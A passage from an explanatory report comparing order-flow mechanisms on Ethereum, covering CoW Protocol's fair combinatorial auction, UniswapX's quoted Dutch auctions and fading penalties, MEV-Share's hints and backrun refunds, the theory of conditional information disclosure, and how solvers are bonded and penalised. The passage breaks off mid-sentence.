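The floor also leaves most of the division open. The two people with opposite trades would each get 90.9 tokens from the pool. A solver could instead give each of them 100, or it could give the first 91 A, sell the other 9 A to the pool for 8.9 B, and give the second 108.9 B. Both bids pass the fairness test. The traders receive 200 tokens in total from the even split and 199.9 from the uneven one. If both tokens have the same outside price, the even split scores 0.1 higher and the auction prefers it, but only because selling to the pool loses a tenth of a token.

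### What the simulations found

Before the vote, a forum post also titled *CIP-67* reported a simulation based on 35,501 past auctions from late February and early March 2025.

| | One winner per batch | Fair combinatorial auction |
|---|---|---|
| Orders executed the first time a solver proposed a solution for them | 68.8% | 91.6% |
| Total score | 5,732 ETH | 5,799 ETH |
| Solver rewards | 64.6 ETH | 81.6 ETH |

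The main benefit was speed. A third more orders went through at the first opportunity, while the total score rose by only 1.2%. Rewards rose by 26%. On the smaller networks Gnosis Chain and Base, the changes in speed and rewards seemed much smaller.

The simulation split solutions that solvers had submitted under the old rule into smaller bids, assuming that splitting reduced efficiency by 1%. It left out failed settlements and couldn't show how solvers would change their bids under the new rule. The gain in speed is fairly convincing because it comes directly from allowing several winners. The small gain in score is much less certain because it depends on the assumed efficiency loss and on which joint bids the test would exclude.

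For these past auctions, the shortcut for choosing winners did almost as well as a full search. It did much worse in a second experiment with invented bids from 15 solvers on seven orders, scoring 142 on average against 194 for a more thorough search. Batches at the time usually contained far fewer than seven orders, but the shortcut could fall well short as they grow. CoW Protocol's core team reserved the right to replace the shortcut.

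CoW DAO announced the new auction as a 33% improvement in throughput, a figure that comes from simulation rather than live trading. The real effect would now be hard to measure because CoW DAO has since also changed the reward cap, the fees and the payments for losing bids.

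## UniswapX: selling one order at a falling price

UniswapX runs a falling-price auction, called a Dutch auction, for each order. Many orders never reach the falling stage, because Uniswap Labs, the company that runs the system, first asks selected fillers for quotes and gives the filler with the best quote a head start.

### From quote to final check

Suppose Ana wants to sell 1 ETH for USDC on Ethereum. Uniswap's *Auction Types* and Uniswap's *Architecture* describe what happens.

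1. Ana enters the trade. Uniswap Labs calculates what Uniswap's own pools would pay and asks a group of approved fillers, called quoters, for offers. If the best offer beats the pools, Ana sees that offer. Otherwise she trades with the pools as usual.
2. Ana signs an order. It states how much ETH she gives, how much USDC she asks for at the start, the minimum she will accept, how the amount falls between the two and when the order expires. It also authorises the reactor, UniswapX's settlement contract, to take her ETH.
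3. Uniswap Labs asks the quoters again. The highest bidder gets the exclusive right to fill the order for about 24 seconds, or two blocks. If prices have moved and the new offers are too low, the order goes out without an exclusive filler.
4. If the chosen quoter doesn't fill the order, anyone may do so. The amount of USDC required falls for about a minute, and then the order expires.
5. Whoever fills the order sends it to the reactor, which works out how much USDC is due at that moment and transfers Ana's ETH to the filler's contract. That contract can sell the ETH to a pool or pay from the filler's own stock. The reactor then checks that Ana has received her USDC. If she hasn't, the whole transaction fails and she keeps her ETH.

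The original version asked for quotes only before the trader signed. According to Uniswap's *Request for Quote (RFQ)*, quoters couldn't tell which requests would turn into orders, and some orders went unfilled. Quoters now receive two rounds of requests but don't know which round they are in, so they have to treat every quote as one they may need to honour. Uniswap Labs also sends each request in both directions, ETH for USDC and USDC for ETH, to hide which way Ana wants to trade.

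Ana has to trust whoever runs the later round, because by then she has signed a range of acceptable amounts and a dishonest auctioneer could give her the lowest. Her order therefore names a cosigner, currently Uniswap Labs, to set the exact terms within that range. The reactor can enforce her minimum, but it can't check that the best quote won because it has no record of the quotes.

### The cost of thin competition

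In its audit of the original contracts, OpenZeppelin (2023) describes a linear decay:

amount due = start − (start − minimum) × (time elapsed ÷ duration)

Suppose the price on Ana's order starts at 3,000 USDC and falls to 2,970 over 60 seconds, or 0.50 USDC per second. We ignore fees and start after the exclusive period. A filler who can pay up to 2,990 could fill the order at 20 seconds, but would make no profit. If the next best filler can pay 2,984, which the price reaches at 32 seconds, the better filler gains by waiting until just before then, when it pays slightly more than 2,984 and keeps almost 6. With no rival, it would wait the full minute, pay 2,970 and keep 20. The price Ana gets therefore depends on how much the second-best filler can pay.

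Fillers usually have to guess what their rivals can pay. Each one then has to choose in advance the amount at which it will accept, so the auction is equivalent to a first-price sealed-bid auction. *An Analysis of Intent-Based Markets* (Chitra, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula for how far below its limit a filler should accept. If every filler's limit is equally likely to lie anywhere between 2,970 and 3,000, a filler who can pay 2,990 should behave as follows.

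| Number of fillers | Accepts at | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,970 USDC | 60 seconds |
| 2 | 2,980 USDC | 40 seconds |
| 5 | 2,986 USDC | 28 seconds |
| 10 | 2,988 USDC | 24 seconds |

On Ethereum, the order can be filled only when a new block arrives, every 12 seconds. If blocks arrive at 24 and 36 seconds, the order requires 2,988 in the first and 2,982 in the second. In the example where one filler can pay 2,990 and the other 2,984, the better one fills at 24 seconds, because its rival could take the order in the next block. Ana gets 2,988, more than she would if the order could be filled at any moment. But if the better filler could pay only 2,987, both fillers would have to wait for the block at 36 seconds. Ana would get 2,982, and the fillers would compete by paying the block builder to place their transaction first, with money that could have gone to her.

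Robinson, who helped design UniswapX, co-wrote a model of how much a seller loses to arbitrageurs in such auctions and how long a sale takes. Both depend on the starting price, how fast the price falls, the asset's volatility and the time between blocks.

UniswapX now uses the same sequence on every chain, with quotes first, then an exclusive period, then a falling price. It times the exclusive period and the falling price in seconds on Ethereum and in blocks on ten other chains. On those ten chains, the amount falls along a bent line instead of a straight one, and the exclusive period lasts only about two to four seconds.

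Until June 2026, Base and Arbitrum had no exclusive period. On Base, fillers competed by paying fees for priority in a block, and Arbitrum ran an open Dutch auction. Uniswap's *Filler Overview* had argued that fast blocks let fillers find the right price without quotes. Uniswap (2026) then announced that both chains would switch to a quote system, which gives approved quoters the first chance to fill an order.

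### The exclusive period as an option

*UniswapX* (Adams, Zinsmeister and colleagues, 2023), the system's white paper, calls the exclusive right a "free option". An option gives its holder the right, but no duty, to trade at a fixed price.

Suppose the chosen quoter has offered 2,995 USDC for Ana's ETH. If the market price rises to 3,001 within the 24 seconds, the quoter fills the order and gains 6 USDC. If it drops to 2,985, filling the order would lose 10 USDC, so the quoter may let the exclusive period lapse, which Uniswap calls fading. The order then opens to everyone at or slightly below 2,995, and its price falls until somebody accepts, probably at 2,985 or less. Ana therefore bears the cost of the fall, although the quoter would have kept the gain from a rise.

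Some orders let other fillers step in during the exclusive period if they pay a premium. Uniswap's *Filling Dutch V3 Auctions* uses a premium of 0.25% as its example, at which a rival would have to pay Ana 3,002.49 USDC. This limits how much the chosen quoter can gain if the price rises a lot, but doesn't help Ana if it falls.

The option is worth little on one small order. If ETH has an annual volatility of 60%, the option is worth about 0.63 USDC if it lasts 24 seconds and 0.22 USDC if it lasts three, by a standard approximation. Competition may lead quoters to pass some of this value on to Ana through higher quotes. But a quoter willing to fade can afford to quote more than one who always fills, so without penalties the least reliable quoter would tend to win.

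Uniswap Labs tries to prevent this by choosing who may quote. Under Uniswap's *Become a Quoter* rules, a firm needs the company's approval and must fill at least five test orders within the exclusive period. It must then answer every request within half a second, even if only to decline.

Uniswap's *Filler FAQ* counts a fade whenever the exclusive period ends and nobody has filled the order. The quoter then receives no requests, on any chain, for a cooldown of

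15 minutes × 1.5^(fades − 1) × 2^(previous offences in a row).

One fade suspends a quoter for 15 minutes, two in the same period for about 22, and one that follows an earlier offence for 30. The offence count resets when a periodic check finds no new fades. Uniswap Labs may also remove a quoter whose fade rate stays above about 10%.

The formula counts fades but ignores their size. Fading on Ana's order saves the quoter 10 USDC. On an order for 500 ETH, the same price change would save 5,000 USDC, and the cooldown would still be 15 minutes. The rule probably deters habitual fading well, but is much less effective against fading on a large order when the market drops suddenly. Quoters also risk only future business, whereas CoW Protocol's solvers post a bond.

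### Why few fillers enter

Competition among fillers helps traders a great deal, but Chitra and colleagues model why fillers stop joining before large profits disappear. Each potential filler must pay to enter, for example to build the necessary software, and enters only if its expected profit exceeds that cost.

A filler's expected profit falls quickly as the number of rivals grows. When limits are spread evenly between 2,970 and 3,000, as in the table above, a filler that doesn't yet know its own limit expects to earn 5 USDC from Ana's order with one rival, 1 USDC with four and 0.27 USDC with nine. With evenly spread limits, the number of entrants grows only with the cube root of the number of potential fillers. It grows with the square root if limits follow an exponential distribution, in which a few fillers can pay far more than the rest.

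For 100 potential fillers, Chitra and colleagues give about five and ten entrants respectively. These numbers illustrate the growth rate and aren't forecasts, since the actual count also depends on costs. In the example with evenly spread limits, Ana would receive 2,990 USDC on average with five entrants, compared with 2,999.40 if all 100 took part.

Attracting many fillers doesn't guarantee the trader a good price. If a few fillers can occasionally offer extraordinarily good prices, every filler may enter in the hope of being one of them. But the winner only has to beat the second-best filler, whose price may be much worse, so the trader may still get a small fraction of the best possible price.

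More surprisingly, additional fillers can make the trader worse off. In an extension of the model, fillers search for good prices, and the search becomes more expensive as others join, for instance because they all need the same scarce token. Each filler then searches less. If the cost of searching rises more than in proportion to the number of fillers, the loss from weaker searching can outweigh the gain from competition. When it rises with the square of the number, going from two fillers to five roughly halves the trader's expected gain. (A single filler would be worse still, since it would have nobody to outbid.)

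This could justify limiting the group of quoters, especially for rarely traded tokens. But the model includes no estimate of how quickly search costs rise in practice, so it doesn't show whether UniswapX has too many fillers or too few.

### How concentrated the market is

More than 2,000 addresses have filled UniswapX orders, but Chitra and colleagues counted 12 that did so in January 2024, and the three largest handled about 79% of the volume. *Execution Welfare Across Solver-based DEXes* found that two market makers, SCP and Wintermute, together handled more than 90% of UniswapX's volume between August 2023 and February 2025. On 1inch Fusion, the top three handled 80%.

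Zhang provides the most recent figures, based on daily data up to March 2026. Zhang measures concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. The index is 1 when one firm has the whole market and 0.5 when two firms split it equally, so dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration.

| On Ethereum | Index before December 2025 change | Index after | Equivalent number of equal firms |
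|---|---|---|---|
| UniswapX | 0.365 | 0.522 | 2.7, then 1.9 |
| CoW Protocol | 0.176 | 0.241 | 5.7, then 4.1 |

The two increases had different causes. On UniswapX, the break came on 31 December, when one filler's share rose by 18 percentage points. On CoW Protocol, it came within days of the reform that tied solvers' maximum reward to the protocol's fees. That reform made large orders more rewarding, and solvers with large stocks of tokens have an advantage in filling those orders. Concentration rose among large orders and fell among small ones. This pattern remained when Zhang left out the biggest solver, although most of the overall increase in concentration disappeared.

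Zhang found no change in the average price that CoW Protocol's users received after the reform. However, the test could reliably detect only changes of about 0.07% or more, and the studies of price improvement suggest that a smaller change could still matter.

### Whether traders get better prices

Two studies compare what traders received with what they could have got from Uniswap's pools, after transaction fees. Neither covers MEV-Share.

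Bachu, Wan and Moallemi (2024), in *Quantifying Price Improvement in Order Flow Auctions*, examined 16,044 swaps between WETH and USDC from November and December 2023. About 11,400 came through Uniswap's interface and 4,600 through 1inch's. They compared each swap with a simulation of the best route through Uniswap's pools at the end of the same block. On average, Uniswap's users did 0.046% better than the simulated route and 1inch's users did 0.043% better, or $4.60 and $4.30 on a $10,000 trade. Most of the gain came from access to additional sources of tokens.

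These averages give large trades more weight. For trades below $25,000, the results were too noisy to show a reliable gain. The averages also include swaps that the interfaces sent to ordinary pools. An interface chooses UniswapX when its quote looks better, so counting only UniswapX orders would overstate the gain. Two of the study's three authors worked at Uniswap Labs, but they published their method and used open-source tools that others can check.

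*Execution Welfare* covers UniswapX, 1inch Fusion and CoW Protocol from August 2023 to February 2024. It compares each trade with a single Uniswap pool at the start of the block. For trades between USDC and WETH, all three protocols beat the older v2 pool, but only CoW Protocol consistently beat the newer v3 pool.

| Larger USDC–WETH trades | Improvement over the v3 pool |
|---|---|
| CoW Protocol | Over 0.2%, sometimes nearly 1.5% |
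| 1inch Fusion | About 0.05% to 0.1% |
| UniswapX | About 0% to 0.1% |

On UniswapX, trades below 5 ETH tended to do about as well as the pool or slightly worse. With PEPE, a less widely traded token, the ranking of the pools reversed. The protocols easily beat v3, which held little PEPE, but improved much less on v2, which held most of it. A large improvement can therefore reflect a poor comparison pool.

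Bachu and colleagues found that UniswapX offered a clear gain over a whole network of pools, while *Execution Welfare* found little gain over a single pool. Trade size probably explains part of this apparent inconsistency, since small trades count for little in a volume-weighted average.

CoW Protocol's lead is also uncertain. *Execution Welfare* measures prices when a trade executes, so it misses any cost of waiting for the auction. CoW Protocol's solvers also received about 16 million COW tokens a year at the time, which may have subsidised better prices. Both studies include only orders that were filled. If fillers avoid orders when the market moves against them, the data leave out the traders with the worst experience.

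### One order at a time or a batch

Uniswap's *How Dutch Auctions Deliver Better Swaps* (2025) argues that traders shouldn't have to wait for other people's orders. A filler can take an order as soon as it is profitable, most swaps settle within one block, and 80% have settled at a better price than the quote. The 80% figure compares swaps with quotes from Uniswap's own system, not with prices from a batch auction. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) independently supports the point about waiting, finding that batch auctions impose costs through forced delay and uncertain execution.

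UniswapX auctions each order separately, but fillers can still gain from matching orders with each other. Under the white paper's design, they may use other UniswapX orders as a source of tokens and bundle several orders into one transaction. But to match two orders, a filler has to win both, each with its own timing and price, and it needs to share the gain only if a rival could make the same match. A batch auction lets solvers bid for the pair, which puts more of that gain up for competition.

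This loss is probably small at present. Direct matches made up only about 1% of the value traded on CoW Protocol in the 2023 sample, even though its auction allows them. Solvers can also match orders across protocols. According to *Understanding "An Analysis of Intent-Based Markets"*, they matched millions of dollars of CoW Protocol orders with limit orders on 1inch in November 2023. For an ordinary swap of widely traded tokens, the number of competing fillers probably matters more than whether the auction handles orders separately or in batches.

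### A one-sided offer

Ana's order is a conditional commitment that depends on the time and on how much USDC reaches her. The filler makes no matching commitment. Even the chosen quoter is held to its promise only by the threat of losing business, because the reactor can't force it to fill. As with a CoW Protocol order that a solver fills from its own stock, Ana moves first and there is no commitment between traders.

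Moving first would give Ana an advantage if she knew what fillers could pay. She could sign an order for a fixed 2,990 USDC, and the best filler would have to accept or get nothing. The falling price lets her find a buyer without that knowledge, but she loses whatever the winner gains by waiting.

The fillers do face something like a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two of them can each pay 2,990. If both waited until the order fell to 2,970 and each had an even chance of getting it, they would earn 10 each on average. But either could earn almost 20 by accepting a moment earlier, which drives the price back up towards 2,990. A binding promise to wait if the other waits would solve their problem at Ana's expense. She benefits from conditional commitment only as long as the fillers can't use it among themselves. Because there are so few of them, an agreement would be easier to reach.

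## MEV-Share: revealing part of a transaction and sharing the profit

The players in a program game can read each other's programs in full, but someone who trades directly with a public pool can lose money if others read the transaction first, as in a sandwich attack. A trader who hides the whole transaction misses out on income, because nobody can bid for the right to backrun (trade directly after) a transaction they know nothing about. Flashbots launched MEV-Share in April 2023 to let traders reveal part of a transaction and receive most of what a searcher bids to backrun it.

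### From a transaction to a refund

Suppose Ana buys a token from a pool and raises the token's price, so someone could make $100 by trading right after her. The Flashbots documentation and the guide *Searching On MEV-Share* describe what happens next.

1. Ana's wallet sends her signed transaction to Flashbots Protect, a private alternative to the public queue, which passes it to the MEV-Share node.
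2. The node publishes selected facts about the transaction, called hints, on a stream that anyone can read.
3. A searcher replies with a partial bundle, an ordered list of transactions that must go into a block together or not at all. It contains the searcher's own signed trade, but only an identifying hash in place of Ana's.
4. The node inserts Ana's signed transaction, simulates the bundle and drops it if it fails. It accepts only backruns, so the searcher can't use the bundle to trade ahead of her.
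5. The node sends the completed bundle to block builders on the condition that Ana receives a set share of the searcher's bid, 90% by default.

If the searcher bids $80, Ana gets $72, the builder or the block's proposer gets $8, and the searcher keeps $20 before transaction costs. If nobody makes a profitable bid, her transaction goes ahead as an ordinary private one.

Builders calculate the refund from what the searcher pays, as Flashbots' *Combined refunds* explains. Ana therefore gets 72% of the profit in this example, even though Flashbots describes the refund as 90% of the MEV that a transaction creates. Her share depends on competition between searchers. A searcher without rivals might bid only $10, and Ana would get $9.

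### How much to reveal

The default hints reveal the transaction's hash and, for trades on the main types of pool, which pool it uses and that it is a swap, but not the amount or direction of the trade. Flashbots' *MEV Refunds* lists two alternatives, "Max Privacy" and "Max Refund". The table shows how the choice might affect Ana, assuming that searchers bid 80% of their expected profit and that working with the default hints costs them an extra $15.

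| Setting | What searchers learn | Profit | Bid | Ana's refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max Refund | The contract and function she calls, her inputs and the resulting logs | $100 | $80 | $72 |
| Default | The pool, and that she is swapping | $85 | $68 | $61.20 |
| Max Privacy | The hash only | Unknown | Probably none | Probably $0 |

The searcher pays extra because it doesn't know how much to trade. It can write a contract that reads the pool's balances after Ana's trade, infers her trade from the change and calculates the best backrun. This is accurate but uses more computation, which costs money on a blockchain. Or it can guess, for example by sending one bundle for each direction and letting the wrong one fail. If the backrun were worth only $10, the searcher wouldn't attempt it at a cost of $15, and Ana would get nothing.

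Revealing more of a transaction can expose the user to a sandwich attack. Passerat-Palmbach and Wadhwa (2025), in *Differentially Private aggregate hints in MEV-Share*, point out that a searcher who knows the exchange, the two tokens and the amount can submit the attack's two trades separately. The searcher sends the first directly to a builder with a high fee, then submits the second through MEV-Share, where it looks like an ordinary backrun.

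Competition can make this attack unprofitable. The pool in the earlier sandwich example holds 1,000 A and 1,000 B. If a trader pays in 100 B and there is no attack, the backrun is worth 9.1 B to anyone who can buy A elsewhere for 1 B. If an attacker pays in 100 B first, the two purchases raise the price enough that the backrun is worth 33.3 B. If rivals bid nearly that amount for the backrun, the attacker loses about 9.1 B overall, because it paid 100 B for 90.9 A. The trader receives 15.2 A less than without the attack, but gets a refund of about 30 B.

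This protection disappears if the pool is the only place to buy A, because rivals then have no A to sell unless they already own some, while the attacker has just bought 90.9. Revealing hints is therefore riskier and less rewarding for a trader in an obscure token.

In a reply to Flashbots' *Announcing MEV-share beta*, one user saw no use for partial disclosure, because people would want either complete privacy or the highest refund, and any hints that made a refund realistic would reveal nearly everything. Flashbots answered that, according to feedback it had received, the name of the pool alone could be enough for a reasonably effective backrun.

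How much searchers learn also depends on how well they decode the hints. Subbu's April 2026 draft research proposal on the Flashbots forum, *How Informative Are MEV-Share Hints?*, analysed 6,843 hint events recorded over about a week. A naive reading linked 0.9% of them to exchanges or aggregators. Decoding the function selectors, short codes that show which function a transaction calls, raised the share to 54.6%. Another 31.1% were plain token transfers, which usually offer a searcher little.

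Function selectors aren't among the default hints, so many of these traders, or the developers of their wallets, had apparently chosen to reveal more. The figures come from one week and a preliminary classification, and they don't show how many of the trades were worth backrunning. Most of the trades went through aggregators, whose routes are harder to simulate than a trade with a single pool.

Passerat-Palmbach and Wadhwa propose a different kind of hint, a total over many transactions with random noise added. For example, the node could publish roughly how much all participating traders are about to swap on one exchange. The noise would satisfy differential privacy, a standard under which adding, removing or replacing one transaction changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy and requires more noise, with an average size of

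the most that one transaction can change the total ÷ ε.

If each trade is capped at $10,000 and ε is 0.5, the noise averages $20,000 in either direction. That hides any single trade but makes little difference to a total of $2 million. Ana could then measure how much privacy she gives up and decide what refund would make up for it. But a backrun exploits one particular trade, so a total can only help a searcher guess better.

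### What depends on what

MEV-Share combines several conditional commitments, and different parties enforce them.

| Commitment | Takes effect only if | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|
| The searcher's trade and payment | They come after Ana's transaction in the same bundle | The builder |
| Ana's refund | A bundle with a successful bid gets into a block | The builder |
| Ana's own trade | The pool gives her at least her minimum | The pool's contract |

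The searcher commits to trading after a transaction it can't fully read. This is safe if its contract cancels the trade whenever it would lose money. Like the signer of an order, the searcher relies on a guarantee about the outcome instead of reading everything the other side will do.

Ana has already agreed to swap at her limit price, whether or not a searcher pays her a refund. She can't make the swap conditional on nobody using knowledge of it to trade ahead of her. A contributor to Flashbots' *MEV-Share* design thread explains that the blockchain can't distinguish an attacker who knew about her trade from someone who happened to buy first. A limit price rules out bad outcomes, but it can't be used to tell why the price moved. This is the main argument for keeping trades secret as well as setting conditions on them.

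Ana has to trust the node to keep the rest of her transaction secret. She also has to trust the builders, who see everything and could keep the refund, which is one of the ways builders can defect. Flashbots requires builders to agree to a set of principles before they receive transactions. A user in the design thread asked what anyone could do if a trusted builder replaced the bundle and kept the money, but nobody answered there. According to Subbu, searchers trust builders to pay refunds but don't consider payment guaranteed.

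The searcher must trust the same parties, since a dishonest node or builder could copy its strategy. A refund is also a separate transaction with its own fee, and Subbu reports that bundles can silently fail if the refund settings don't cover that fee.

A contract protects only Ana's limit price, as on CoW Protocol. The refund depends on software that builders run off the blockchain.

### Whether backrun auctions help traders

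MEV-Share's clearest benefit is the money it returns to users. In February 2024, ten months after the launch, Flashbots reported that it had refunded 227 ETH to more than 1,400 users from about 8,000 backruns. The average refund was 0.028 ETH, or $57 at Ana's exchange rate of $2,000 per ETH. One refund of 10.83 ETH made up nearly 5% of the total.

However, searchers backran fewer than 1% of transactions. Flashbots attributed this largely to how little the hints reveal, though many transactions presumably offered no profitable backrun. Most users therefore benefited only from avoiding the public queue, which a private channel without an auction would also let them do.

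In theory, backrunning can also give traders fairer prices. *Do backrun auctions protect traders?* (Macpherson, 2024), a study funded by Flashbots, models a batch in which an arbitrageur may trade after every user. If each arbitrageur considers only one opportunity at a time, their trade always returns the pool's price to the outside price. The next user then gets a price that earlier trades haven't distorted, so their place in the queue doesn't matter.

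This changes when one arbitrageur has a good chance of winning two opportunities in a row. The arbitrageur can leave the price slightly too high after one trade, hope that the next user buys, and profit on the second opportunity. Macpherson calls this blind sandwiching because the arbitrageur only needs to know which trades are likely, not see the trade in between. The distortion shrinks to zero as consecutive wins become less likely or users' trades become smaller. A rule against consecutive wins would be easy to evade, since one firm can use several identities.

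The model ignores trading fees and assumes that arbitrageurs can always trade at a fixed price elsewhere. Both simplifications matter for obscure tokens, where actual attacks have concentrated. In *No Place to Hide*, Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026) searched three years of data ending in June 2026 for sandwich attacks on Ethereum transactions that had never entered the public queue. They found 30,607 attacks by seven bots that probably belong to one operator. The gross profit was about $622,000, or $20 per attack.

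Including unprofitable attempts, 62.7% of the victims' transactions had passed through at least one backrun auction. Many had passed through several, which together can reveal more than any one of them does. MEV Blocker, a rival service, shows searchers most of a transaction's details but mixes real transactions with fakes. MEV-Share identifies each transaction by the hash of its hash. If a wallet sends the same transaction to both services, a searcher can prove that it is real by hashing its MEV Blocker identifier again and finding the result in MEV-Share's feed.

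Of the victims that Heimbach and colleagues could link to an auction, 28.3% appeared in both feeds. This makes it plausible, though not proven, that the attacker matched them. Only 7% appeared in MEV-Share alone, and most of those were in sandwiches with several victims, so the attacker may have been targeting someone else. MEV-Share's hints therefore seem fairly safe on their own, though the records are incomplete, and riskier when combined with another feed.

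In 68.1% of cases, as in the earlier pool example, no other active pool traded the same pair directly. For attacks within a single block, Heimbach and colleagues could rule out a profitable backrun for 62.1% of the victims. Disclosing these victims' trades exposed them to an attack with little or no prospect of a refund. Heimbach and colleagues suggest that auctions withhold such trades from searchers altogether.

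### Rivals and use in 2026

MEV-Share's main rivals are MEV Blocker, which has ties to CoW Protocol, and Blink, which merged with a similar service called Merkle in 2026. Each protects traders in a different way.

| Service | What searchers see | Who can take part | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEV-Share | The hints that the user selects | Anyone | Searchers lack information |
| MEV Blocker | Most details, without the signature | Anyone, or a selected group | Searchers can't tell real trades from fakes |
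| Blink | The full transaction | Approved searchers | Blink chooses whom to admit |

For *Private MEV Protection RPCs*, Vinyas and Janicot (2025) sent 273 sets of identical transactions through the four services that existed at the time. MEV Blocker produced the largest backruns, averaging 0.0035 ETH per swap, compared with 0.0009 ETH for Flashbots. Blink and Merkle paid the user nothing in the test because they refund only customers who register for a key. Swaps between ETH and USDC produced no backruns on any service, since trades of ordinary size barely move the price in such large pools.

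Vinyas and Janicot both work for CoW DAO. Their results partly conflict, with the summary giving Flashbots' average as 0.0016 ETH. MEV Blocker gave prices 0.21% better than Flashbots, but with 98 swaps the difference could easily be chance. The test still supports the general point that searchers find larger backruns when they see more of a transaction. It doesn't compare any of the auctions with a private channel that reveals nothing, so it can't show whether the auctions leave traders better off overall.

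MEV-Share is still running, and Heimbach and colleagues collected data from its public stream up to July 2026. Its market share is less clear. Flashbots Protect, which feeds it, carried about 3% of Ethereum's transactions in April 2023 and 2% in early 2024, and more than two million accounts had used it by late 2024, according to Flashbots' *The MEV Letter*. Subbu's 6,843 events show traffic in 2026 but may not include everything on the stream.

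The attack data give a rough idea of how MEV-Share compares with its competitors. Of the largest bot's victims from November 2025 to June 2026, 74% had used Blink, 30% MEV-Share and 14% MEV Blocker, with some using more than one. These are shares of victims, not of all users, and Blink's share may be high because its full disclosure makes its users easier to attack.

Flashbots no longer relies only on hints. In August 2025, its *Enabling TEE searching for Protect fast mode* announced that searchers working inside protected hardware would receive the full contents of transactions sent in Protect's fast mode, while other searchers would still get hints. Flashbots did this to improve refunds, which suggests that the user who saw little value in partial disclosure was at least partly right.

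### Disclosure that depends on the recipient

MEV-Share sends its hints to everyone, including searchers who plan sandwich attacks, so Ana must choose hints that are safe even for the worst recipient to see. She would do better if she could reveal the whole transaction to searchers who had committed to backrunning it fairly, and nothing to the rest.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies commitments of this kind between players who have private information, such as how much they value a token. Each player submits a commitment device, as in the model of Kalai and colleagues, but the device also determines who receives the player's information. Disclosure is verifiable, so a player can withhold information but can't lie about it.

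Their example concerns two countries on the verge of war over territory. The first offers a split without knowing whether the second has a strong army. War is destructive, so both would prefer a split that reflected their real chances of winning. The second country could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point in its defences, which the first country could then attack. A strong country may therefore refuse inspection. If the first country thinks the second is unlikely to be strong, it offers less than a strong country would accept, and they fight.

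With conditional disclosure, the second country can refuse to admit the inspectors unless the first has committed to offer a suitable split and not to exploit the weak point. The first country then learns what it needs to make a fair offer.

The main result is a folk theorem. In equilibrium, these devices can support exactly the payoffs that are feasible and interim individually rational. Interim individually rational means that each player, whatever their private information, expects at least the lowest payoff the others could force on them without revealing their own information to that player. Every efficient outcome that meets this condition can therefore be supported. In earlier work on commitment without disclosure, outcomes also had to give nobody a reason to lie about their information, and this requirement can rule out efficient bargains between a buyer and a seller.

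Like Tennenholtz's programs, the matching devices in the proof punish any player who submits a different device. They also share all their information with each other but withhold it from the deviating player. This secrecy is part of the punishment, because a player who knew the others' information might find a way to avoid being punished.

Matching devices are as fragile as programs that compare texts, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also construct a version that extends Oesterheld's simulating program. With a small probability ε, the programs now disclose as well as cooperate without further checks, and a shared random signal makes them do so together. This leaves a small opening for exploitation, and a player who deviates can gain at most

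u × ((1 − ε)^−2 − 1),

where u is the highest payoff that anyone can get in the game. With ε at 0.01, that is about 2% of u.

Letting other players read a program may also reveal its owner's secrets, because the code may contain them. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the private data separate from the strategy, or letting copies of the programs inspect each other in a sealed box that deletes its contents if a program tries to leak anything. The players don't need a third party to make decisions for them, but they all have to trust the box.

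MEV-Share lacks the central feature of this model, because Ana chooses her hints before any searcher responds and the node sends them out regardless of what the searchers have committed to. The node also learns her full transaction and acts as a mediator, which the devices in the theory don't need. Blink's disclosure does depend on the recipient, but it is based on the firm's identity and reputation rather than a commitment that Ana's software could inspect. Protected hardware comes closer, because a searcher receives the full transaction only if its program runs where it can't pass the contents on.

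## What holds solvers to their bids

A solver that wins the auction for Ana's order on CoW Protocol promises to deliver the amount it bid, 0.9988 WETH in the earlier example, within about 36 seconds. Nothing on the blockchain can force it to do so. A smart contract runs only when someone sends it a transaction, so it can reject a bad settlement but can't settle the order on its own.

The settlement contract enforces only some of CoW Protocol's rules for solvers. The protocol's servers enforce others, and CoW DAO enforces the rest by vote.

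| What Ana relies on | Who enforces it | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| She pays only if she receives at least 0.993 WETH | The settlement contract | The settlement fails and she keeps her DAI |
| Only an approved solver can settle her order | The settlement contract | The settlement fails |
| The winner settles its bid within three blocks | CoW Protocol's servers, after the deadline | The solver loses its reward and pays a penalty |
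| She gets at least the price that the main public pools offered | CoW Protocol's core team and CoW DAO, after the trade | The solver repays the difference or loses part of its bond |

No settlement can break the rules in the first two rows, which protect Ana's 2,000 DAI. But whether she trades at all, and how much she receives above her minimum of 0.993 WETH, depend on the other two.

The contract could also enforce bids if solvers deposited the promised tokens before each auction. But a solver that plans to buy Ana's WETH from a pool doesn't have it yet, so requiring deposits would rule out much of what solvers do.

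### Entry checks and bonds

A solver can post its own bond or join a pool that CoW DAO has funded for newcomers. A full bond is $500,000 in stablecoins plus 1.5 million COW, held in an account that CoW DAO owns. One solver team put the total at about $750,000 in May 2026.

Solvers that join the shared pool must give CoW Protocol documents showing who owns the company, and the passports of one or two of its main developers. New solvers can practise on real orders without settling them, then settle a small number in a test environment. They start live trading on Arbitrum, a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, and need a further evaluation before they can work on Ethereum itself. The core team normally runs the "driver", the software that sends a solver's transactions, and holds its keys. A solver can take over the driver by posting a smaller bond of its own.

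The shared pool makes entry affordable but weakens the deterrent, because a solver that misbehaves puts other people's money at risk. A co-author of a May 2026 *CIP-Draft* on simplifying the pool warned in its discussion that a large malicious act by one solver could use up the bond and halt many others until CoW DAO refilled it. The draft would set aside 20% of each member's rewards towards its own bond. A solver team replied that even a top solver would need about 16 years to save a full bond that way.

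### When defaulting is cheaper than delivering

A solver that misses the deadline owes the runner-up's score, up to a cap. On Ethereum, CoW Protocol currently sets the cap for each unsettled order at 0.01% of the order's value or $20, whichever is less. (The percentage is a tenth of that for pairs of tokens whose prices move together.)

In the earlier example, the best two bids for Ana's order scored 12 and 11.90 DAI. Without a cap, a winner that defaulted would lose its 0.10 reward and pay an 11.90 penalty, for a total loss of 12 DAI. A score measures how far a bid is above Ana's minimum, so the winner would come out ahead by defaulting only if the market moved so far that nobody could profitably fill her order at that minimum, which is a sensible point at which to give up.

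The cap reduces the penalty to 0.20 DAI. Defaulting is now cheaper whenever

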